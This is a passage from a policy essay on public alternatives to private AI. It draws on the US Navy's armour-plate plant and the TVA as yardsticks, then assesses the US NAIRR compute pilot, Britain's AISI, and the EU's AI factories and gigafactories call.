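Before the First World War, the US Navy had three suppliers of armour plate and suspected them of colluding. According to American Heritage's *Armor Plate Scandal*, steel companies had been reluctant to build the specialised plants in the 1880s because the technology was difficult, orders depended on politics, and the Navy would be almost the only customer. Carnegie and Bethlehem built plants after the government pressed them to. The Bureau of Ordnance's *The Armor Question* records that in the 1890s the Navy agreed to pay an average of $550 a ton for the armour of two battleships. Congress had set no limit on the price for those ships, but it did for the next three.

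In 1906 a private rival brought down the price of armor plate. Marine Review's *Armor Plate Contract* (1906) reports that Midvale bid $70 to $95 a ton less than Carnegie and Bethlehem. The Navy gave Midvale half the order and divided the rest between the other two, who had to accept Midvale's price of $346 a ton.

The competition faded. Josephus Daniels, who became Navy Secretary in 1913, complained that the three companies' bids seldom differed by more than a few dollars and were often "identical to a cent", according to the 1914 newspaper report *To Break the Armour Ring*. By 1916 the price was $425. A Senate committee said it had found every sign of collusion but no proof. According to *Origins*, an exhibition page on the plant's history, Daniels concluded that only the threat of a public plant would produce reasonable bids.

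The Senate passed a bill for an $11 million government plant that would make 20,000 tons a year. Bethlehem Steel replied with statements to Congress and advertisements in 3,257 newspapers. Bethlehem was an interested party, but its arguments contain unusually precise numbers and show how hard it is to agree on a yardstick.

Daniels estimated that the government could make armour for $262.79 a ton. Bethlehem accepted that about $262 matched its own experience, but only for work inside the plant at full capacity. The estimate left out administration, insurance, taxes, depreciation, and interest on the money invested. Bethlehem had been running at about a third of capacity, which raised manufacturing costs by 30%, according to a 1906 Navy board. At two-thirds of capacity, the increase was 10%. With everything included, Bethlehem put its cost at two-thirds capacity at about $399 a ton, before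 profit.

Two careful accountants could thus have valued the same steel at $263 or $399 a ton. Compared with paying $425 a ton, a 20,000-ton plant would save the Navy about $3.2 million a year at the lower figure, which excludes overheads, or about $0.5 million at the higher one, which includes them. Bethlehem also compared prices across countries. Britain paid $503 a ton, Germany $490, France $460, and Japan, which had a government plant, $490. That comparison favoured the companies, but it doesn't show whether $425 was close to their costs.

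Bethlehem offered the Navy a price of $395 for at least five years. If the Navy didn't trust that price, the company would accept indefinitely whatever price the Federal Trade Commission, the government's competition regulator, considered fair. It made these offers because its $7 million armour plant was useless for anything else. Any price above the direct cost of production was better than losing the whole investment, as Bethlehem told Congress.

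The evidence doesn't show how much the threat of a government plant contributed to the $30 price cut. The cut came soon after the plant became likely, but the Navy was planning more battleships at about the same time, and Bethlehem attributed the cut to the larger orders it expected. The threat more clearly explains Bethlehem's offer to accept an outside price. Bethlehem wrote that it made the proposal "rather than have our plant rendered useless", and it is hard to imagine a company volunteering for price regulation otherwise.

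Robert Kuttner, co-editor of The American Prospect, later asked Sitaraman and Alstott about the political response of private firms that recognise the risk from a public option. Bethlehem's campaign is a good example. It made a reasonable argument that a public plant would crowd out private producers, which Alstott and Sitaraman call one of the central objections to public provision. The Navy expected to need 24,000 tons a year, so a public plant making 20,000 would have left 4,000 for three private plants that could make a combined 32,000.

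Congress rejected the offer and authorised the plant in August 1916. If all three companies had matched Bethlehem's price, accepting it would have saved about $3.6 million over five years without any construction. But supporters of the plant worried that the price would rise again once the threat had passed. Threats to build a public alternative generally have this weakness. The government can usually make the threat only once, and must then either build the alternative or find another way to hold the firm to its promise.

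The public alternative took three and a half years to start producing armour. Workers broke ground at South Charleston, West Virginia, in August 1917, and influenza and labour shortages delayed them. The armour section started production in February 1921, according to *Construction*, another page from the same exhibition. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1921–22 then sharply limited battleship building, and the plant closed in 1922, according to e-WV's *Charleston Ordnance Center*. Bethlehem had warned in 1916 that the Navy's needs might change before the plant was ready. It was right about the risk, though it had expected fast cruisers to be the reason.

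Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*, concludes that the plant "failed in its intended purpose". Camp also finds that the closed plant had some use as a threat, since the government used it to push private industry towards fair labour standards. The Navy kept it on standby until June 1939, when the steel company Carnegie-Illinois agreed to run it for the government for its costs plus a fixed fee. Camp's history covers a single plant and has no similar, unthreatened industry for comparison, so it can show what officials intended and how companies reacted, but not what armour would have cost if Daniels had never proposed the plant.

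Bethlehem also made an argument about quality that applies to public AI. It said that in a government plant one department would inspect another, and the inspectors would be tempted to pass bad steel. The Navy had made Bethlehem bear the loss of 600 tons that failed its tests, worth $255,000. Dixon and Holden make the opposite argument about services such as prisons and immigration detention, where quality is hard to write into a contract and private companies have a reason to cut corners. Armour was relatively easy to judge because the Navy could test each batch against a specification. A model's accuracy on tax questions is also fairly easy to test, but it is much harder to check from outside whether its developer was careful with safety.

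### Electricity in the 1930s

Franklin Roosevelt worked under Daniels in the Navy Department, and Camp credits Roosevelt with carrying the idea of the armour plant into the New Deal. In a 1932 campaign speech in Portland, Oregon, Roosevelt argued for public electric power. He compared a community's right to run its own power system to a birch rod in a cupboard, which a parent rarely has to take out. Similarly, the town in the worked example saves money because a public model is available, even though it never uses the model.

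Electricity suited a yardstick much better than armour did. A unit of electricity is the same product everywhere, and hundreds of local monopolies sold it, so comparisons were easy. The companies also couldn't move their lines to another town. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power to local public systems. Customers of private companies elsewhere could point to its rates and ask why theirs were higher. Towns near enough to the TVA could also buy its power instead of a private company's.

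The companies disputed the comparison on much the same grounds as Bethlehem had. The TVA's dams also controlled floods and improved river navigation, so its accountants had to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to electricity. The more they assigned to flood control, the cheaper public power looked. The TVA also had access to federal money and didn't face the same taxes as a private company. A private utility could reasonably object to being held to the TVA's rates, although customers might still have preferred them.

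It is hard to tell from public and private rates whether such a yardstick worked. If it did, private companies would have cut their rates until the gap with public rates closed. But there would also be no gap if public ownership made no difference.

A better test compares private companies that faced a threat from public power with those that didn't, before and after the threat appeared. This can still mislead because public power didn't arrive at random. It went to places with suitable rivers and to towns where people were already angry about high rates, which might have fallen anyway. Growing demand for electricity also spread the cost of power lines over more sales, and in 1935 Congress tightened control of the holding companies that owned many utilities. Researchers have to separate all of these from the effect of the yardstick before they can attribute a fall in prices to public power.

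### Where AI differs

The armour plant took four and a half years to go from an act of Congress to production. Four and a half years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. A public model that took as long to build would face products that did not exist when the government approved it.

Age alone doesn't ruin a public model as an outside option, though. Suppose private services improve until they are worth 150 to the state, while the public model stays at 50. The private price rises to 60, but without the public model it would be 85, so the saving is still 25. The saving depends on how useful the public model remains to the state, and a widening gap with the frontier doesn't by itself make it less useful. An assistant that drafts letters well this year, for example, will probably draft them just as well next year.

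An old public model can also lose its value because the work gets harder or because free alternatives overtake it. A model that finds weaknesses in government software is less useful once attackers have better models. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones. If the public model were a year behind, even a ministry that refused to buy anything would be better off falling back on a downloaded model, as long as it had machines to run it. The public model would then be worth having only if officials had a reason to distrust or avoid the downloaded models, perhaps because of where they came from.

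Upkeep is a bigger problem for AI than it was for armour. The Navy could reopen its plant seventeen years after closing it in 1922, but an AI model would need replacing after about a year and a half. A government would therefore have to pay for new models regularly, and the cost of staying close to the frontier has risen steeply. Schneier estimated in an early essay that a single training run cost upwards of $100 million, and reasoned that governments could afford it. Anthropic spent about sixty times that on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and a public lab would have to pay for research as well as training to keep up.

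A lab that lost a government's business would lose one account, whereas Bethlehem would have lost its whole plant. The difference is largest when computing capacity is short. Suppose the lab could sell the same capacity to a bank for 60. It won't serve the state for less than 60, and a state with a public model worth 50 to it won't pay more than 50 for the private service, so they make no deal. The state then has to use the public model, so that model needs to be good.

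A cost yardstick for AI would soon face Bethlehem's objection. A public body that runs an open-weight model on its own machines learns what it costs to answer a question, including chips, electricity and staff. That would help a ministry judge what a cloud company charges to run the same model. But serving customers is only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill. The company could object that the government's estimate left out the rest, as Bethlehem did when it said the government had counted only the shop work. A government could judge those other costs only by doing the same kind of research itself.

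Shleifer's price rule would be risky for frontier AI even if governments had the cost figures, because it rewards a firm for cutting any cost, including safety testing. A lab that skimped on testing would keep the savings for a while, and its lower spending would then reduce the price paid to more careful labs. Medicare's hospital payments raise a similar concern, that hospitals will discharge patients too early. Any government that paid labs this way would have to set a testing standard first and check that labs met it.

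Public models might be more useful as a yardstick for practices than for prices, because one working example is enough to disprove a claim that a rule is impossible to follow. For example, Swiss public institutions built Apertus, a large language model, using appropriately licensed data, which shows that it can be done. But Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab could still answer that nobody has done it with a frontier model.

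## Public research compute and public expertise

A Swiss team trained Apertus on a public supercomputer. Most academic researchers have had nothing comparable. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an early 2024 essay from Hyperdimensional, put Stanford University's stock of Nvidia H100 chips at several hundred, when Meta expected to own 350,000 by the end of the year. Several governments now run programmes to narrow that gap. They use "public compute" for three arrangements, which differ mainly in who can end them.

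A public body that buys its own computers pays a large sum upfront, but no company can then withdraw the service. The chips age quickly, however. The US Department of Energy offered researchers time on its Summit supercomputer when the National AI Research Resource pilot began in January 2024, and shut the machine down that November.

A public body can also rent time from a cloud company, which gives it immediate access to new chips for as long as it keeps paying. Hyperdimensional expects renting from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft to cost significantly more than owning in the long run. That should hold if researchers keep the machine busy, but an owned machine costs nearly as much when idle, while a renter pays only for the hours used.

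Companies can also donate credits, each worth a certain amount of computing time or model use, for a public body to hand out. Credits cost the government almost nothing, but the donor decides how many to give, what researchers may use them for, and whether to give more next year.

### The American pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines public machines with donated credits. It grew out of a 2020 law that required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. The task force finished its work in 2023, and NSF opened a pilot in January 2024. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (Antypas, 2024) explains that NAIRR was needed because many people who could contribute to AI research lacked the resources, which were expensive and hard to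 navigate.

More than a dozen other federal agencies joined, along with 28 companies, non-profits and foundations. The agencies mostly brought data and expertise. According to NSF, NASA offered datasets and help training models on them, and the National Institutes of Health offered biomedical data and computing platforms. The Department of Energy brought supercomputer time.

The companies contributed most of the new computing. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million in time on its cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together they account for about seven-eighths of the $57 million in pledges for which NSF gives a dollar value. Other firms gave in kind. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NSF one million hours on H100 chips, equivalent to running 114 chips nonstop for a year.

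Many of these pledges were for particular kinds of research. Anthropic offered Claude access to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social impact. A project to look for safety problems in Claude would have fitted OpenAI's subjects but not Anthropic's, so the donors had some say over which questions the pilot could answer.

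Applying to the NAIRR is much easier than applying for a grant. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes a process in which a team fills in a form and attaches a three-page project description. If the request arrives by the 15th of a month, reviewers decide by the end of the following month. A start-up allocation, for getting code running, lasts about three months, and a full research allocation lasts about a year. University researchers, non-profits, public agencies and small businesses with federal grants can all apply, and graduate students need only a letter from their adviser. Teams that receive an allocation must publish their results and make what they produce publicly available.

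The amounts of computing power are modest. Nvidia's offer gives a team at least four of its DGX machines, which normally have eight chips each, for a month or more. A few selected teams can use thousands of newer chips at a national facility in Texas. Granted puts the capacity of the whole network at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second, but doesn't state the precision of those calculations. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it corresponds to about 3,800 H100 chips, roughly one per cent of the number Meta expected to own at the end of 2024.

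The programme has nevertheless reached many people. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reported more than 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months. After two years there were more than 600 teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, and by September 2026 NSF was reporting over 800 projects. These numbers measure access, and it is harder to say how much good research resulted. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine through the programme. He would presumably have found computing time elsewhere, but a doctoral student at a small university might not have.

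### The operations centre and the money behind it

On 1 September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources, build a single national website for requesting them, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the NAIRR pilot.

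The centre will not add any computing power, because NSF ruled out paying it to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or to run competitions that select new ones. Granted defends this design by arguing that the number of chips was never what held NAIRR back. It says a researcher at a small regional university had no obvious place to apply, nobody to ask when a job failed, and no assurance that the programme would still exist in eighteen months. That is plausible for someone who needs thirty chips for a month, but a help desk does little for a team that lacks the chips to train a large model.

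The task force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, according to Hyperdimensional. The spending bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 included $30 million for the pilot for the fiscal year, according to the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). The $30 million understates public spending on research computing, since NSF pays for its supercomputers under other headings. The office that runs NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025 (NSF, 2026). Even if all of that went to NAIRR users, it would be little more than half of what the task force recommended spending a year.

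A claim that NAIRR received an extra $400 million for fiscal 2026 also circulates, but NSF's budget documents don't support it. The AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists the 2026 total for AI as still to be determined and gives no separate amount for NAIRR. The figure may come from a different programme, NSF's announced $400 million over four years for twenty Programmable Cloud Labs, which are automated laboratories for testing new technology and not a supply of computing time.

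The administration's budget request includes $655 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2027, about a third less than the $965 million in the 2025 plan. Congress may reject the cut. For fiscal 2026, the President proposed cutting NSF's total budget by half or more, but Congress cut it by $310 million, about 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Neither the administration nor Congress has proposed funding close to the task force's estimate for NAIRR.

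Congress has not made the NAIRR programme permanent, despite the headline on Granted's guide. In March 2025, representatives from both parties reintroduced a bill to establish it, which had not passed by that September (Tech Brew, 2025). Senators reintroduced their own version in 2026. According to Congress Docket, the Senate bill would place NAIRR within NSF by law and require it to be running within a year of enactment. In early September 2026, MeriTalk still described the pilot as lacking permanent status. NSF has made only a five-year agreement, which depends on the centre's performance and available funds and includes a review after two years, and a future NSF director could let it lapse.

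### Britain, California and New York

Britain's AI Research Resource runs on publicly funded machines. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each at least as powerful as an H100. A smaller machine in Cambridge, called Dawn, uses Intel chips. If NAIRR's figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Isambard-AI alone exceeds it, even though Britain has a fifth of America's population. The British government said in 2025 that it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

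Comparisons of public supercomputers need care because governments advertise performance in different units. Britain says Isambard-AI can reach 21 exaflops, but that figure is for lower-precision arithmetic, which chips do faster. At 16 bits, the same machine would reach about five exaflops. The number of chips is a better guide when the chips are of similar age.

California has made much less progress and is still planning its public computing cluster. Legislators first proposed the cluster, called CalCompute, in a 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. A September 2025 law revived the idea and provided for a consortium to design the cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027.

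Hyperdimensional opposed the original plan for a California state cluster because the state faced a $68 billion budget deficit and had little experience running such facilities. It also argued that the cluster would favour California's own universities, and that if New York and Massachusetts copied it, the states would bid against one another for scarce chips. New York did start its own cluster, Empire AI, in which several universities share a machine at Buffalo. The federal government has since decided to encourage state efforts rather than replace them. NSF plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, with awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years and no more than one per state or region. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) explains that the money will pay for coordination and training, while the partnerships must find their own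 machines by owning them, renting them, or asking a company for credits.

### What public researchers can find out

Officials rely on firms to explain AI partly because the firms run most of the relevant experiments. Public compute lets other people run some of them. For example, a university team can use a public machine to examine the internals of an open-weight model, retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, and publish the results even if the developer objects. Hyperdimensional argues that this matters most for unsolved problems, such as understanding how models work internally and making them behave as intended, because companies might not share what they learn about controlling their models.

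An ordinary allocation limits which models a team can study. A team with four Nvidia machines has thirty-two chips. If they are H100s, it can run a very large open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro only after heavy compression. Compression can change how a model behaves, so a test of the compressed version might miss a fault in the original or find one that the original doesn't have. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used a public machine in Illinois to measure how reliable and robust compressed models are, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Anyone who tests large models on a small budget needs these measurements.

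Universities are much worse placed to learn how frontier models are developed. A Stanford policy brief cited by Tech Brew concluded in late 2024 that no university could match industry's frontier systems, and NAIRR does little to change this. Hyperdimensional adds that the top labs have already tried most of the ideas that academics try, often on a larger scale, and that they publish less and less. Some public compute is therefore used to rediscover what a lab already knows. This is scientifically wasteful but can still help officials, who can read the university's paper but not the lab's internal research.

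Government evaluators have different needs from other users of public compute. The best known is Britain's AISI, which the government promised priority access to the national machines in November 2023. AISI can use them to build its tests and to experiment on open-weight models, as in its comparisons of open and closed models on cyberattacks. It can't run closed models on them, however many chips it has, because the developers keep the weights. It tests those models through access that the developers grant, and before release that access depends on voluntary agreements.

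Evaluators therefore need the labs' cooperation to answer some of the most important questions. More public compute would not let AISI find out what an unreleased model can do, which safety tests a lab ran and abandoned, what went into the training data, or how staff use the model inside the company. A developer that wants a good relationship with the British government has reason to share some of this, but it can choose when and on what terms. A government that publishes an unwelcome result might also worry that it won't be invited to test the next model.

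In the United States, federal evaluators mostly take part in NAIRR as contributors. According to NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, provides advice on testing and risk management, and the Food and Drug Administration provides test methods. Federal agencies can also apply for computing time, but they must make their results open, which is a poor fit when they hold a company's confidential model. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a secure branch of NAIRR, but its main purpose is to protect sensitive data such as health records.

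Congress has put more money into the evaluators than into NAIRR. For fiscal 2026 it told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, nearly twice the sum for the NAIRR pilot. A bill introduced in February (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the government establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Putting evaluators ahead of NAIRR is probably the better choice if the aim is to reduce knowledge dependence, because an evaluator with a few hundred chips and good access to closed models is likely to learn more about the frontier than one with thousands of chips and no access.

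### Does building AI make a government a better buyer?

A government could also gain expertise by building AI itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, proposed that the US government build its own AI at every layer, from cloud infrastructure to models, and regulate private firms like public utilities. The group expected the benefits to reinforce one another. Mission-driven staff would cost less than contractors, and building systems for public purposes would teach them to judge what private firms were selling. Fewer contracts would then go over budget or disappoint, and firms would charge less because they knew the government could do the work itself.

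That last step is the outside option again. The step before it is about knowledge and doesn't require the government to stop buying. An official who has run a model for ten thousand users knows what it costs per question, how often it fails and which parts of a sales presentation to doubt. The group also claimed that if agencies hand everything to consultants, the consultants take this knowledge with them when the contract ends.

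Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the report's most serious flaw is its treatment of staffing. He says people with the necessary skills cost more than taxpayers would consider affordable, and a government can't simply train its own because trainees will notice that they can earn more elsewhere. He expects talent to keep leaving for industry until government offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

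Lockwood is clearly right about pay if the aim is to build a public rival to OpenAI, since leading labs have offered a few researchers around a hundred million dollars. Judging a supplier takes different skills. A tax office choosing between Copilot and an open-weight assistant needs someone who has deployed both, and many more people can do that than can design the next Claude. AISI also shows that a government can hire from the top of the field if it relaxes its salary rules a little. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay but well below what a lab would offer, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

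Lockwood's counterexample supports the Vanderbilt group's argument more than Lockwood seems to intend. The Department of Energy and NSF have run some of the world's largest supercomputers for decades by paying outside organisations to operate them. The government owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for instance, but a contractor manages it and employs the staff. Lockwood offers this as proof that the state doesn't need to do everything itself. It also shows that the state can have access to people with deep technical knowledge without putting them all on the civil service pay scale, provided that it owns something for them to work on.

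Lockwood also objected to the report's warning that a firm might withhold a product over a political disagreement with the government, asking when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic has since refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which weakens the objection.

Neither side has measured whether agencies that build AI get better contracts. A study could compare the prices and failure rates of similar purchases by agencies with and without in-house developers, though agencies that hire developers are probably already better run. For now, the Vanderbilt claim rests on a reasonable mechanism and some experience with other kinds of government technology. That is enough to justify a small team in each large agency, but not a national AI company.

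NAIRR contributes to public expertise indirectly, because any employer can hire the people it trains. Its 6,000 students can work for Anthropic or NIST, and Anthropic pays more. NSF has meanwhile cut funding for students and researchers while expanding their access to computing. Granted reports that NSF planned to award 1,500 graduate fellowships in fiscal 2027, down from nearly 2,600. Starting in April 2025, it also terminated many existing grants, including some for deepfake detection and other AI topics, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. A lab that loses its students to these cuts may have nobody to use its computing time.

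### Who benefits from donated credits?

The AI Now Institute objected to NAIRR in 2021, while the task force was still planning it. The institute worried that running a national resource on the largest companies' clouds would send them public money and a new generation of users, strengthening the firms that independent researchers should be able to scrutinise.

The pilot has spared taxpayers part of this cost because the companies donated the credits, but its users may still come to depend on those companies. Amazon's pledge to NAIRR included a plan to publicise its own cloud resources to researchers, and Microsoft's included opportunities to work with its scientists and engineers. Nvidia added training workshops and licences for its software at the national supercomputing centres. A team that spends its first year building everything on one company's cloud has a reason to stay there when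 the free credits run out, and it may well use its next grant to pay for the service.

Donations may also make NSF wary of offending its donors. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged more to the pilot than Congress gave it for all of fiscal 2026. An NSF official planning a study that might embarrass either firm would have to consider whether it could reduce next year's credits. This is a small-scale example of the business privilege Lindblom described, in which firms influence officials without having to lobby them.

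Without NAIRR, most of its users would realistically have had to pay the same cloud companies full price or give up their projects. The pilot also spread its users over many suppliers, including Nvidia's competitors AMD, Cerebras and Groq, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which contributed open datasets and models. Skills largely carry over between suppliers. Lockwood points out that much of the software behind private AI is open source and that anyone can help develop it. A student who learns PyTorch, the most common tool for training models, on Microsoft's cloud can also use it on a university machine.

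The best reply, though, is to own more of the machines. NSF is doing some of this. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $81 million to continue building the Texas facility, more than two and a half times the NAIRR pilot's 2026 appropriation. Teams that work there won't depend on a donor's goodwill, but they will still depend on Nvidia for the chips. The AI Now Institute's criticism still applies almost unchanged to projects that run entirely on credits, and the new operations centre can do little about it because NSF has told it not to buy computers.

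## Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union owns supercomputers that researchers and small firms can use, at sites the European Commission calls AI factories. It now also wants time on much larger machines that companies will build and own, at sites the Commission calls AI gigafactories. The two designs give public bodies very different powers over the machines.

### The AI factories

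The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers. The Commission, 38 participating countries and three private members sit on its board. It has about €4.1 billion from EU programmes, and national governments match that amount, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a slide deck for companies interested in bidding. Its 12 supercomputers include JUPITER in Germany, which has about as much computing power as 24,000 H100 chips.

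An AI factory combines a new or upgraded supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, smaller firms and researchers build AI on it. Europe has announced 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, and 13 smaller "antennas" that should give other regions access to the factories.

According to its call for suppliers for the Dutch factory, EuroHPC JU would own the machine and a Dutch foundation would manage it (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Such hosts work under an agreement with EuroHPC JU, and the draft agreement for an earlier supercomputer has clauses on damages and on EuroHPC JU's right to end the arrangement (EuroHPC JU, 2022). After a serious dispute, the public would therefore lose an operator but keep the computer. The host would still have some leverage, because moving a supercomputer out of its building would be slow and expensive.

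Suppliers could bid to build the Dutch machine until the end of April 2026, so at least one of the 19 factories didn't have its new computer by then. It is even harder to tell who has used the others. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026), which summarises the Commission's report on the first year of its AI plan, gives only numbers of sites as its computing figures. EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) does the same. Neither shows how capacity is divided among companies, universities and public authorities.

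Small firms can apply for access through three routes named Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale, according to connic's *EU AI Gigafactories* (2026), a company blog post. EUROPA's developers will train their open model on the network. A count of sites can't show whether the factories have made any ministry or start-up less reliant on American cloud companies. The hours used by each kind of user and the share of applications that EuroHPC JU rejected would be much better evidence.

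### Are the factories in the right places?

In *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, written for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) compared the locations of the first 13 factories with data on patents, scientific publications, start-up investment, job advertisements and electricity prices. Most of the factories are far from Europe's leading AI hubs, and the regions that host them don't cooperate with one another. Only the Swedish and Finnish sites will have electricity about as cheap as in the United States and China.

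Distance from AI hubs matters less for the machines than for the advisers and data specialists who are supposed to turn each site into a local centre for AI. A researcher in Paris can run a job in Finland. Few places in Europe have both cheap power and a large AI industry, so any choice of sites would have included some that lacked one or the other. A more likely explanation for the locations is that national governments pay part of the cost and want a machine in their own country.

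Kyosovska and Renda also question whether Europe is preparing for the right kind of AI. Most of the factories they list are intended partly for large-scale training, and each also serves many industries. Barcelona's, for example, covers health, finance, farming, education, the environment, digital technology and the public sector, which is too broad to be a specialism. The two researchers would rather see Europe make a few ambitious bets on alternatives to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and attach research on trustworthy AI to the factories.

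That choice is still open, because the graphics chips in these machines can train most kinds of neural network. The choice of supplier is harder to reverse. Kyosovska and Renda warn against relying on Nvidia for nearly all the chips, and recommend buying from several firms, favouring open-source designs and investing in approaches that don't use graphics chips. Finland's LUMI, which has about 12,000 AMD chips, shows that a public buyer can choose a supplier other than Nvidia, though AMD is also American.

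### From grants to guaranteed purchases

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. The Commission argues that Europe has a critical shortage of the large-scale computing that companies and researchers need to train and run frontier models, and that the shortage threatens Europe's competitiveness and autonomy. It also expects large, predictable orders to encourage European chip design and, eventually, manufacturing.

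The argument about chips is weaker. The call for bids rewards consortia for installing the most advanced processors available but only encourages them to consider European ones. On the day the call opened, the Commission announced letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winners, so the early orders will mostly go to American designers.

Cost is probably the reason for having companies own the machines, since the shortage, though real, doesn't explain it. EuroHPC JU's official tender specifications, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), put the cost of one gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. Seven would cost at least €28–35 billion, roughly seven or eight times EuroHPC JU's total funding from EU programmes.

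The form of public support changed. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. It later said that each consortium could choose between money upfront and a guaranteed purchase of computing time. The final call offers only the purchase. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique from a European digital policy group, points out that the law would have allowed either.

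The public side thus becomes an anchor customer, committing early to a large purchase so that the builder can finance the project. It pays nothing until the site works. Under the grant option, it would also have received a share of computing time rather than ownership of the machine. The choice therefore had more effect on who loses money if the project fails than on who controls a working site.

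### The call of July 2026

EuroHPC JU published the call on 30 July 2026. It will support up to seven sites in two sizes, called lots, and each site will grow in two phases. The table lists the minimum number of processors in H100-equivalents. National governments must contribute at least as much money as the EU.

| | Medium-scale (Lot 1) | Large-scale (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
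| Processors in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Processors after phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

If all seven sites go ahead and expand, the EU will contribute €5 billion. National money would bring public funding to €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract €20 billion or more from private investors. The Commission and the press usually give the total as €30 billion.

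The EU has committed only the €1 billion for phase 1, from a budget that ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on a 2028–2034 budget that the member states and the European Parliament have not agreed on. The Czech newspaper e15 reports in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* that the Commission has already halved the planned public support from €20 billion. In 2025 the Commission said it would "mobilise" €20 billion, which can include private money, so the cut may be smaller than it looks.

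EU purchases also can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. National governments can contribute the same amount, which brings the public share to about a third. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone. That is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion for a whole gigafactory, so a site near that minimum would receive less.

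The consortium pays for the building, utilities, staff and electricity. This puts the real public share well below the advertised 34%, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with people involved in the bids. The article is right about running costs, but it wrongly says the 34% applies only to AI chips. EuroHPC JU also counted storage, networking, cooling and software as equipment.

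The intended users are European researchers, public authorities, start-ups and established firms. The public side will buy access to a managed platform, on which developers can train, adapt and run their own models, and to ready-made AI, such as a model that a town hall can use without hiring developers. Medium sites will split the public's computing time equally between these two services, and large sites will give 60% of it to the platform. According to preliminary slides from EuroHPC JU, public buyers can pass their time on to others or resell it.

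Fakti.bg's sources complain that the equal split forces operators to reserve half their capacity for training, though training makes up only about 30% of current demand. But the tender specifications apply the split only to the time that public bodies buy, and the platform half can include running models. Operators can sell the rest of their capacity in whatever mix customers want.

A winning consortium has 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. Phase 1 payments then run for five years. When money for phase 2 becomes available, the consortium has 12 months to complete the expansion. If EuroHPC JU signs the first contracts in early 2027, as planned, the first machines should be working by the second half of 2028, more than three years after von der Leyen announced them.

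### Moving deadlines

In June 2025, companies and public bodies submitted 77 informal, non-binding proposals for gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 countries, which the Commission called a robust response. Eighteen member states later signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

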